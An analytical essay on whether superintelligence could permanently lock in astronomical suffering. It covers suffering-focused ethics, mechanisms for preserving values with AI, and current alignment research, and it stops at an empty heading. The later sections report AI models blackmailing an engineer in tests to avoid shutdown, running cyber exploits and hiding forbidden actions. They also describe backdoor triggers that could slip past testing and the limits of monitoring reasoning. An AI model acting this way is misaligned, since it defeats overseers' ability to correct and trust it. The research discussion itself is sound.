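# Permanent superintelligent futures and the risk of vast suffering

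## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive work. Most discussion of its dangers has focused on human extinction. Some people who give special weight to preventing suffering are more afraid that humans or other beings will survive in enormous numbers, that many of them will suffer terribly, and that nobody will be able to end the suffering. They therefore argue against building superintelligence.

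People have built cruel institutions throughout history, but only on one planet, and other people have often managed to resist, reform or outlive them. The argument is that a superintelligence, or a group that controlled one, might keep a cruel arrangement in place indefinitely and spread it to other stars. It has five steps.

1. Superintelligence makes lasting lock-in possible. Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-term future, open until then, is very unlikely to turn out otherwise.
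2. Superintelligence also makes expansion across space possible, and with it populations far larger than Earth could hold.
3. A bad future shaped by superintelligence could therefore be both permanent and vast.
4. A future that humans run without superintelligence stays correctable, meaning that people could still notice a bad state of society and undo it at a realistic cost. It also stays comparatively small.
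5. So the suffering tail, the improbable outcomes that contain by far the most suffering, should weigh heavily in deciding whether to build superintelligence.

The evidence on step 1 is in the section *What lock-in is and how AI could bring it about*. Steps 2 and 3 are covered in *How expansion into space would enlarge a bad future*, and step 4 in *Whether human-only futures stay correctable*. Step 5 is partly a moral claim, and is discussed in *How much weight the worst outcomes deserve* and *What irreversibility adds to the case for waiting*. The main reply to the argument is that permanence could also lock in protections against suffering. This reply is discussed in *How permanence could protect against suffering* and *Whether protection and harm are equally likely to become permanent*.

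Step 3 requires slightly more than steps 1 and 2 establish. A civilisation could lock in its features without ever leaving its planet, or spread widely without any one feature staying fixed. For a bad future to be permanent and vast, the same bad feature has to persist as the civilisation spreads. Step 5 does not settle whether to build superintelligence. A person can give great weight to the tail risk of vast suffering and still favour building it, if the benefits are large enough or if a future without it has bad tail risks of its own.

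### Forgoing superintelligence and delaying it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Sander Beckers, also a philosopher, objects in *AAAI* ("Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", about 2018) that without a proper theory of intelligence, it is unclear what surpassing humans in these areas would mean. The five steps don't require a general scale of intelligence, only a system that can out-plan and outwork human institutions. The system doesn't have to be conscious, as long as it controls what happens to beings that are.

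A human-only future is one in which nobody ever builds superintelligence and humans keep making the decisions. In a January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. sketched a strict version in which humans remain the dominant technological species for more than about 10,000 years, narrow AI hardly advances, nobody uploads a mind to a computer, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. The argument does not require a version this strict. A human-only future could also contain long lives, capable narrow AI and even settlements on other planets, so the word "small" in step 4 does not follow from the definition and needs support. H.F. added a note to the post that same month, giving up the idea that permanently stalling technological progress is realistic.

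A human-only future may count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's (2013) definition, even if it looks safe to someone worried about vast suffering. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One of the four classes of such risk is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to their feasible maximum. A mature civilisation need not have built every technology, but it must be able to develop and deploy each one quickly if it chooses. Humanity might therefore still qualify as mature if it could readily build superintelligence and declined to, but it would probably not qualify if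 it ended the research for good.

Opponents of superintelligence also differ over whether to forgo it, which means never building it, or delay it, which means building it later, if at all. Beckers's essay concludes that humanity should not attempt to create a conscious AI, but a note adds that this could change if someone found a method certain to avoid extreme artificial suffering. This is formally a delay, but the condition is so demanding that in practice it comes close to forgoing. The distinction matters for step 4, because a case for forgoing needs human-only futures to stay correctable for as long as humans last, while a case for delay needs this only for the length of the wait.

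### What an s-risk is

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. This wording follows Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). The threshold is high because past suffering on Earth includes that of every war and famine, as well as the suffering of animals. By 2020, about 70 billion land animals were being killed for meat each year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

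An earlier definition used a different benchmark. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), spoke of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose the future will contain a million times as much suffering as Earth's whole past, whatever anyone does. An event that added ten times the suffering in Earth's past would be an s-risk under the 2017 definition but too small to count under the 2016 one. The 2017 benchmark, Earth's past suffering, has the advantage of being fixed, although nobody has measured it.

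The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide sorts the possible causes of vast suffering into three groups. In agential s-risks, a ruler, a sadist or an AI inflicts suffering on purpose. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other goal. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that builds worker minds and gives them the capacity for pain because pain is the most efficient way to steer their behaviour. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes, like that of wild animals, and that continues because a civilisation that could relieve it has other priorities. How much incidental suffering there could be depends heavily on which kinds of mind can suffer, and that question is unsettled. The simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent superintelligence is to run large numbers of them.

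Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome using a deliberately crude calculus that assigns +1 to a predominantly happy life, −1 to a predominantly unhappy life, and 0 to never existing. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala illustrated the first kind with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. The other two examples below apply the same scoring to invented numbers.

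| Kind of outcome | What it takes | Small example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all suffering in Earth's history | One galaxy in terrible pain, 500 galaxies happy | Strongly positive (+499 galaxies' worth of lives) |
| Net suffering | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | 60 unhappy and 40 happy people now; 100 unhappy and 900 happy in the next generation | −20 now, +780 over both generations |
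| Pan-generational net suffering | Over all lives that will ever exist, mostly unhappy ones outnumber mostly happy ones | One generation of 100 happy people, then ten generations of 60 unhappy and 40 happy | +100 − 200 = −100 |

A single future can belong to more than one of these kinds. The calculus counts people but ignores how intensely they suffer, so a life of steady low-level misery and a life of torture both score −1. The second and third kinds can also occur at any scale. A village of ten people, six of them miserable, is in a state of net suffering but is too small to be an s-risk. A future of either kind is also an s-risk only if the numbers are astronomical.

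The third kind introduces permanence. Sotala and Gloor describe it as a world locked into conditions that never improve. In a footnote, they also mention the possibility of astronomical suffering that continues across all generations, but set it aside. This case is the most relevant to the five steps. If a minority were in agony for as long as the universe can support life, while a much larger population was happy, that future would have a positive score. It would still be the kind of future that the argument's supporters most want to rule out.

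### Why suffering might weigh more than happiness

A suffering-focused view is any moral view that prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. According to the Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most such views are pluralistic, meaning they allow other things to matter too. People hold these views for several different reasons, and those reasons affect how much the views support step 5.

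One argument rests on prioritarianism, the view that benefiting someone matters more morally the worse off that person is. A slight improvement for someone in hellish conditions therefore counts for more than an equal improvement for someone comfortable. Sotala and Gloor point out that future technology might create states of mind worse than any that present biology allows, and beings in those states would then have the highest priority. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the risk of vast suffering but does not make it decisive, since a mild prioritarian could still accept some of that risk for the sake of large benefits elsewhere.

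Another argument concerns who benefits. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we want existing people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The Foundational Research Institute tests this view with a thought experiment in which a traveller has time to visit only one of two planets. On the first, which is empty, the traveller could create a million happy beings. On the second, the traveller could help 1,000 miserable beings to live happily. Many people would choose to help the miserable beings, although going to the empty planet would produce a thousand times as many happy lives. Few people are similarly neutral about creating miserable beings.

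If that intuition is sound, it removes the largest benefit to be weighed against the risk of vast suffering. The usual argument for settling space is that vast numbers of happy people could live there, and on Narveson's view their absence would be no loss. Benefits to people already alive would still count. However, the view has a well-known difficulty. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably hard to formulate any acceptable theory of value in which adding people is neutral. Versions that avoid the problem tend to be more extreme, treating a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences at all.

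The most demanding view holds that some suffering is so bad that nothing can outweigh it. The Foundational Research Institute asks readers to choose between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of perfect bliss in a simulated world. Many would refuse the torture. To those who would accept it, the Institute replies that striking a bargain for oneself does not settle what one may impose on others. It describes a computer that can produce conscious experiences, with a tenth of its capacity available for painful moments and the rest for happy ones. The moments are unconnected, so nobody who has the pain gets the pleasure. It is then hard to say what it would mean for the pleasure to be worth the pain, or for whom it would be worth it.

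This last view makes the upside of superintelligence irrelevant whenever torture-level suffering is at stake. It does not automatically favour human-only futures, because torture happens in those too. Someone who holds the view has to ask which path contains less torture in expectation, and so depends on steps 1 to 4 more than anyone else.

### The stake of views that treat happiness and suffering alike

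Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so they consider a future with 10²⁰ miserable lives as bad as one with 10²⁰ happy lives is good. They value extinction at zero, so for them a permanent future in which misery predominates is far worse than extinction, by as much as a utopia of the same size is better. Sotala and Gloor conclude that classical utilitarians should avoid pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances.

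Classical utilitarians disagree with suffering-focused views about the other two kinds of outcome. They may accept astronomical suffering, or a period of net suffering, in exchange for even greater happiness. They also see forgoing superintelligence as a much greater loss, because they count every happy life that never comes into being as a loss. Step 5 can therefore persuade them only if the estimated probabilities of the very good and very bad futures favour it, whereas a much smaller chance of the bad ones can persuade a person who gives suffering extra weight.

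Many other moral views also give reasons to prevent extreme suffering. Minds in extreme pain are unlikely to be flourishing or to have their preferences satisfied, and on a theory of rights, a being trapped in suffering has lost any meaningful autonomy. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people who are unsure which morality is correct have reason to focus on preventing severe suffering, because most views endorse this, while they disagree about what is positively valuable. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to keep humanity alive and reflecting, so that later generations can act on moral truths nobody has yet noticed.

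### Where the argument came from

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011, revised until 2019) is an early statement of the worry. Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced, not counting happiness. The essay argues that people who want to reduce suffering should offer to accept expansion into space in return for stronger safeguards. It does not recommend trying to stop the technology, because somebody would probably continue the work and preventing them would take extreme measures.

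The chart of risks in Bostrom's 2013 article plots how many people a disaster affects against how badly it affects them. Beyond "crushing" severity, Bostrom wrote "hellish" in brackets. He explains in a note that, under some theories of value, there are states much worse than death, and adds, "We will not explore these conceptual possibilities in this article."

In 2016, Althaus and Gloor wanted to separate s-risks from existential risks, a term that in practice had come to mean extinction. Their example was an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The victims would be one in ten billion, hardly a failure of humanity's potential, but their suffering would be immense. Daniel (2017) instead presented s-risks as the worst existential risks in *S-risks*, a talk in Boston. Sotala said in the Future of Life Institute interview that either classification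 could be right, depending on how one reads "potential" in Bostrom's definition.

Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper gave examples for the "hellish" category that Bostrom had put in brackets on his chart: "extended torture followed by death" for one person and "global hellscape" for everyone. It also tied s-risks closely to superintelligence. Half of its survey covers suffering that a superintelligence might cause, and the other half covers suffering that might arise without one, from ruthless economic competition or from technologies that make cruelty easier, and that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent. The paper recommends research on aligning AI with human values and on fail-safe designs, and does not call for abandoning superintelligence. The scenarios that a superintelligence could prevent are an early objection to step 4.

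Beckers does reach a prohibition, through a shorter argument that requires neither lock-in nor space travel. The argument is that AI systems themselves might suffer far more than humans can, and that humanity can be certain of avoiding this by never creating conscious AI. But Beckers concedes that no acceptable strategy is certain to prevent extreme human suffering, so the essay offers less assurance about human-only futures than step 4 does.

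Lock-in became more prominent in the following years, partly in response to doubts that anyone today can predictably affect suffering in the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk responds in its guide with the idea of persistent states, a term Greaves and William MacAskill used in 2021 for conditions of the world that last for a very long time once entered. If some of these states are more prone to s-risks than others, people need only foresee which one the near future is heading for. Drawing also on 2022 work by MacAskill and by Finnveden and colleagues, the Center suggests that the first AI able both to defeat its rivals and to keep its own goals from changing could start such a state.

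Estimates of how likely s-risks are still vary. Sotala and Gloor judged s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The later guide considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, but argues for working on them because they are large in scale and neglected, and because the worst cases may be easier to avoid than utopia is to achieve.

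## What lock-in is and how AI could bring it about

Step 1 of the argument is that superintelligence makes lasting lock-in possible. The most detailed case for this kind of claim is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a dominant institution with AI staff could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than superintelligence. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they think somewhat weaker AI might be enough.

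That makes step 1 easier to defend but less useful to people who oppose superintelligence specifically. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, a world that banned superintelligence but built AI of roughly human ability (AGI) would still risk lock-in. Someone who wants to give up superintelligence to avoid lock-in would also have to give up AGI, or at least keep it out of armies, police forces and governments.

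### Three definitions and three test cases

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot foresee things like the weather.

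In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone another way, its consequences are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good one should expect the distant future to be. He regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

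The definitions give different answers in three test cases.

| Case | Ord: almost impossible to change | Finnveden and colleagues: sharp fall in uncertainty | MacAskill: persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | Locked in | Locked in | Yes, though other beings may take humanity's place |
| A ruler could end a cruel policy but never will | Not locked in, if the ruler's own ability counts | Locked in | Yes |
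| A society has finished reflecting but would still listen to a new argument | Not locked in | Locked in, if its conclusions were hard to predict | Yes, if a different history would have led it to different conclusions |

The case of the cruel ruler matters most for the five steps. Under Ord's wording, we have to decide whose abilities count, because the ruler can change the policy but the victims cannot. The decision is harder if the ruler has created beings who could change the policy but don't want to. A definition based on probability avoids the question, and an ability that nobody will ever use is worth nothing to the victims. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if a successful revolution against a stable worldwide tyranny remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its potential but lose most of its expected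 value.

When lock-in is measured by probability, a reflective society that settled on its values after centuries of debate can count as locked in to the same degree as one whose leader made a hasty guess permanent. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Calling something locked in is therefore not in itself a criticism.

Extinction is a less clear case of lock-in than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation while Earth remains habitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Extinction would rule out a human future, but others might still live here, so no one can count on it to end suffering.

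A locked-in future can also keep changing. It might cycle through booms and busts forever. Or many independent groups might head into space in different directions, so that no common authority could ever reunite them. That would lock in a lack of coordination, whatever values each group held or later adopted.

### Storing values without loss

A regime that wants to last needs a record of what it stands for. Writing has preserved some values for thousands of years, but a text holds little information, and nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using a whole mind as the record. If engineers learn to emulate human brains on computers, a regime could keep its founders' minds on file and consult them. Otherwise, it could train an AI by having it discuss borderline cases with the founders at length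 until it could predict their verdicts. The record would then be the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the AI behaves, which a computer can copy exactly.

Storage devices sometimes corrupt the bits they hold, but keeping several copies and taking a majority vote corrects most errors. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a probability of 0.01 of being wrong at any given check, and that errors in different copies are independent. A majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

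3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The figure is about 0.00001 for a majority of five and about 0.0000003 for a majority of seven. Each additional pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times rarer.

This steep decline matters because small risks add up over long periods. If a computer checked the copies every day and overwrote the wrong ones, five copies of a bit would fail about once in 280 years. Seventeen copies would have less than a 1% chance of failing once in a billion years, and thirty-five copies of each bit would protect a trillion bits equally well. Real hardware is far more reliable than this example assumes, and modern error-correcting codes need much less duplication. Similar methods protect calculations, and the extra hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

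The calculation depends on errors being independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, so a careful regime would spread its copies around the planet and replace any it lost. But every copy would still have any flaw that was in the original. Error correction can keep an AI's weights unchanged, but an AI acting in a changing world must keep learning, and its values may change in the process.

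### Staff who stay loyal

Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, which is one reason regimes fell. AGI could do these people's work. Finnveden and colleagues think AI staff could eventually be much more reliable than human staff. Developers could build them without competing desires for status or survival, test them in many simulated crises and inspect their internal computations.

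The remaining worry is value drift, in which an AI's values change as it learns. Some AIs might keep their goals separate from everything else they learn, in which case protecting one file would be enough to prevent drift. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and AI values may be too. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe an institution that could keep pursuing its original goals even if some of its AIs drifted from them. Its main precaution is to give little power to any AI that has been learning for long.

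For routine work, the institution would often reset its AIs to a state it had already tested. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that keeps a snapshot of one perfectly loyal AI and continually replaces its workforce with fresh copies. In jobs that require long experience, such as research, supervisors that have seen less of the material would have to approve each new design or idea.

For a major decision, the institution could start up several copies of the original AI, describe the situation to each in a different order and let them confer. It would have reason to suspect drift if the original heard a fair summary of what its experienced successor wants to do and firmly objected, or if the copies reached different verdicts depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. If nobody could tell whether an AI had drifted or had learned something, the institution could choose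 a safe, mediocre option and keep its AIs away from the question in future. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress.

These precautions have two weaknesses. First, an AI could behave well in every test and badly only when it met an input that its testers could not produce. For example, the input could be the prime factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to recognise. Only close supervision or a reliable way of reading the AI's internal computations would protect against this. Second, voting removes drift only when the drift is random. Copies of one AI have the same blind spots, so a bad argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest.

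The institution would also have to control everyone outside its staff. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly need to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. As an upper limit on the cost, they consider assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so another decade at those rates would bring the cost down to between about $300 and $15,000 per person per year. They expect that much less surveillance would be enough.

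### Constitutions, immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill combines these elements in an example. Suppose a country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to make its constitution permanent. It could do so in four steps.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It builds all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, to bring disputes to this AGI, and to stop anyone from building forces that would not.
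3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether the working copies, which go on learning, still have the same goal.

The last step, he writes, would be like conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

A regime could use this method within a single country, without ruling the world, and the result would last as long as the country kept a stable share of global power. Two countries could also program their automated armies to uphold a treaty, if each could verify what the other had built. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a treaty could remain in force even after both sides came to regret it.

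A regime could preserve a person instead of a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because people care about their own happiness in particular. Longer biological lives would also keep the same people in power, though the effect would be weaker.

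Values could also persist without anyone living longer. Until now, each generation has grown up with values somewhat different from its parents'. If most new beings are AIs, their makers will choose their preferences, and parents may become able to choose their children's. MacAskill argues that a dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to support the regime. Nobody in such a population would be inclined to object on behalf of those who were suffering, either. Ordinary people could have the same effect without a dictator by passing on the morality of their day. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and moral progress may work similarly.

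People might even make their own values permanent. A religious believer could use advanced neuroscience to make their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could push many others to prove their loyalty by doing the same. Some preferences would be self-protecting. For example, someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting to, has no motive to undo the change.

New technology has often disrupted established values and institutions. Printing helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented. Finnveden and colleagues think it could fade much earlier, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake an institution with unlimited loyal AI. They also suggest that values could become locked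 in without anyone planning it if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, anyone could easily align an AI with any goal, and no goal gave its holders an advantage over others.

### How a short hold on power could become a long one

A regime does not need all of this technology when it takes power. In one of MacAskill's examples, a world government is very likely to hold power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure its rule for another 20, and those 20 to secure it for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

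Whether the process works depends on how the risk changes from stage to stage. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, seventeen stages cover about 1.3 million years. If the regime has a 5% chance of losing power at every stage, it has about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, its chance of survival is about 90%, however many stages follow. Escape velocity therefore requires security to improve faster than new dangers appear, and a government whose risk stays the same at every stage will probably fall eventually.

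The aims of such a regime could also become fixed gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that is unsure of its values at first, makes society stable in other ways, and over hundreds of years becomes less and less likely to change its mind. There might then be no single moment that outsiders could recognise as the lock-in.

### Feasibility and likelihood

Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that very stable institutions are feasible, and say little about whether anyone will build one. They are confident in the arguments about preserving information and fending off disasters and rivals, but less certain that AIs would stay faithful to an institution's goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

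They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve that by giving up growth and new ideas. To last billions or trillions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable and survive physical events that science cannot yet predict, and it might also meet aliens. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they suggest a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

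The 20% is the probability that trillion-year stability is feasible, not that such a society will exist or that it will be terrible. Suppose, for illustration, that if such stability is feasible, there is a 10% chance that somebody achieves it, and then a 10% chance that the result includes vast suffering. The overall probability would be 0.2%. But the argument needs far less than a trillion years. A million years of suffering on many worlds would easily be an s-risk, and stability over that period is the part of the case the authors are most confident about.

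MacAskill gives a personal estimate of how likely lock-in is. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. A one-third fall in variance lowers the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, by only about 18%. On this view, most of the range of possible outcomes would still be open in 2100. Some of the reduction could also come from ruling out the worst futures, since variance depends on the spread of both good and bad outcomes.

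There is reason to expect that somebody would try to bring about lock-in. Rulers have often wanted to entrench their beliefs, and some have killed on a huge scale to do it. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars of southern France in 1209, which killed about 200,000 people. If AI caused generations' worth of upheaval in a few years, leaders who only wanted to survive might also build systems of surveillance and enforcement. Finnveden and colleagues note that making these systems last much longer might then take little extra effort.

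They also argue that if society has a fixed chance of entering a permanent state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. But the yearly chance might not stay fixed, and the argument applies to good permanent states as much as to bad ones.

Even if a rich society could afford stability, powerful groups would still have to agree on what to make permanent or defeat one another. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement a bigger obstacle than cost. They also say that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not alter if they later changed their minds.

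### Objections to permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. He adds that software degrades over time even though it does not die. He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

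This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone, but Finnveden and colleagues rely on restoring earlier minds and do not assume a separate module. A company cannot bring back its founders as they were on the first day and ask them whether the current managers have departed from their aims. Hanson's remark about software is harder to answer. Programs often fail because the systems around them change, and an old set of values could become unusable for the same reason. A regime would have to either stop the world from changing or keep reinterpreting its goals for new conditions, and the goals could drift with each reinterpretation.

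Hanson also doubts that one power could impose its values on everyone. He thinks this might be possible only if a single AI suddenly became far more capable than the rest of the world, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more gradual route. In their toy model, two economies follow the same path of accelerating growth, with size at time *t* given by e^(t²), but one is a single unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as its rival at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2, so a constant lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in size. This result depends on growth continuing to accelerate in this way, and on the laggard not catching up by copying or stealing technology.

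Hanson worries more about regulators. MacAskill's book favours institutions that would limit competition between countries and give humanity time to reflect, but Hanson thinks institutions strong enough to do this could themselves cause lock-in. The same concern applies to any authority powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Drift from unknown sources also remains possible. An AI has to express its goals using concepts, which can change as it learns. An AI told to protect citizens, for instance, might have to decide whether copies of human minds are citizens. But drift would not necessarily help the victims of a cruel regime, because the regime's values could move towards kindness, indifference or something worse.

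Some people hope that all intelligent beings will come to the same moral views if they think for long enough. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could be true, in which case institutions willing to follow philosophical arguments wherever they lead could not lock in many different sets of values. Institutions that refused to think about such questions still could. A cruel ruler is especially likely to refuse. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a dictator can avoid, and that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Moral convergence would therefore give the least protection in the cases that most worry people with suffering-focused views.

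Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in for ever. Finnveden and colleagues also think a first encounter is probably billions of years away. Lock-in would then not be strictly permanent, but that does little to make a bad future acceptable, since a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. The aliens might also have no interest in ending the suffering they found.

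### How well developers can fix an AI's values today

All of this assumes that developers can give an AI particular values and make them last. Current methods can change how an AI behaves in situations unlike those it trained on, but not reliably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude models could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

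A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well in these scenarios and better in a broader audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The benefits of such documents also survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. This result bears most directly on lock-in, but it is weak evidence for lock-in because the later training was meant to make the model harmless and so pushed it in the same direction as the documents. The training did not test whether the values would survive pressure to abandon them, let alone centuries of experience. After learning about the constitution, the models also answered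 questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what they themselves think. A regime that kept its values in an AI would need to know which of these two views determined the AI's actions.

The same methods may be able to instil very different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how they should behave before giving them ordinary alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. This fits the claim that lock-in could preserve many kinds of values, including bad ones.

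Progress on known alignment failures has been quick. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark results for all ten types of failure it worked on, without making the models less capable. This gives some support to the idea that AI could help keep other AI aligned. But the benchmarks measure particular failures, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

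Lindsey (2026), who works on reading the internal computations of Anthropic's models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The written reasoning of recent models is also becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regime that wanted to verify its AIs' loyalty would therefore depend heavily on methods for inspecting their internal computations, and researchers are still developing those methods.

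In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also describe aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem. An army of millions of AI soldiers would be dangerous if they misbehaved 3% of the time when tempted. Having copies of one model vote would not reliably fix this, because their errors are not independent. Nobody today could build the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. They claim that somebody could after much more research, and current results neither confirm nor refute this.

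AI might also fix the values of the people who use it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, model people whose personal assistants learn their values and then gently pull them back towards what they valued in the past. The basic version has two equations:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. The person learns from society at rate w, while the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ and influences the person with strength α. If E changes at a constant rate, the person's values eventually lag E by (α + λ)/(λw) time steps.

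With the study's default values (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person trails by 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the delay to 120 steps. If the assistant instead learns faster (λ = 0.5, with α back at 0.1), the delay falls to 24 steps. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that update quickly and reduce their influence when conditions change. They also warn of "double stagnation", in which institutions follow the values of people whom AI is holding back, so society changes more slowly.

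The paper describes this as a risk of value lock-in, but its basic equations produce something closer to a long delay. If social conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture of the person catches up with them and stops influencing them. In the most dramatic simulation, a strongly influenced population seems to be stuck after a sudden shock, but the run ends 120 steps later. At the default rates, the equations imply that a person under equally strong influence would close nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap every 130 steps or so. The study uses no data on real users, and it measures how well people fit their society, not whether that society is good. Someone who stayed compassionate while everyone else became cruel would count as poorly adapted, though the paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

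### Why failed alignment need not prevent lock-in

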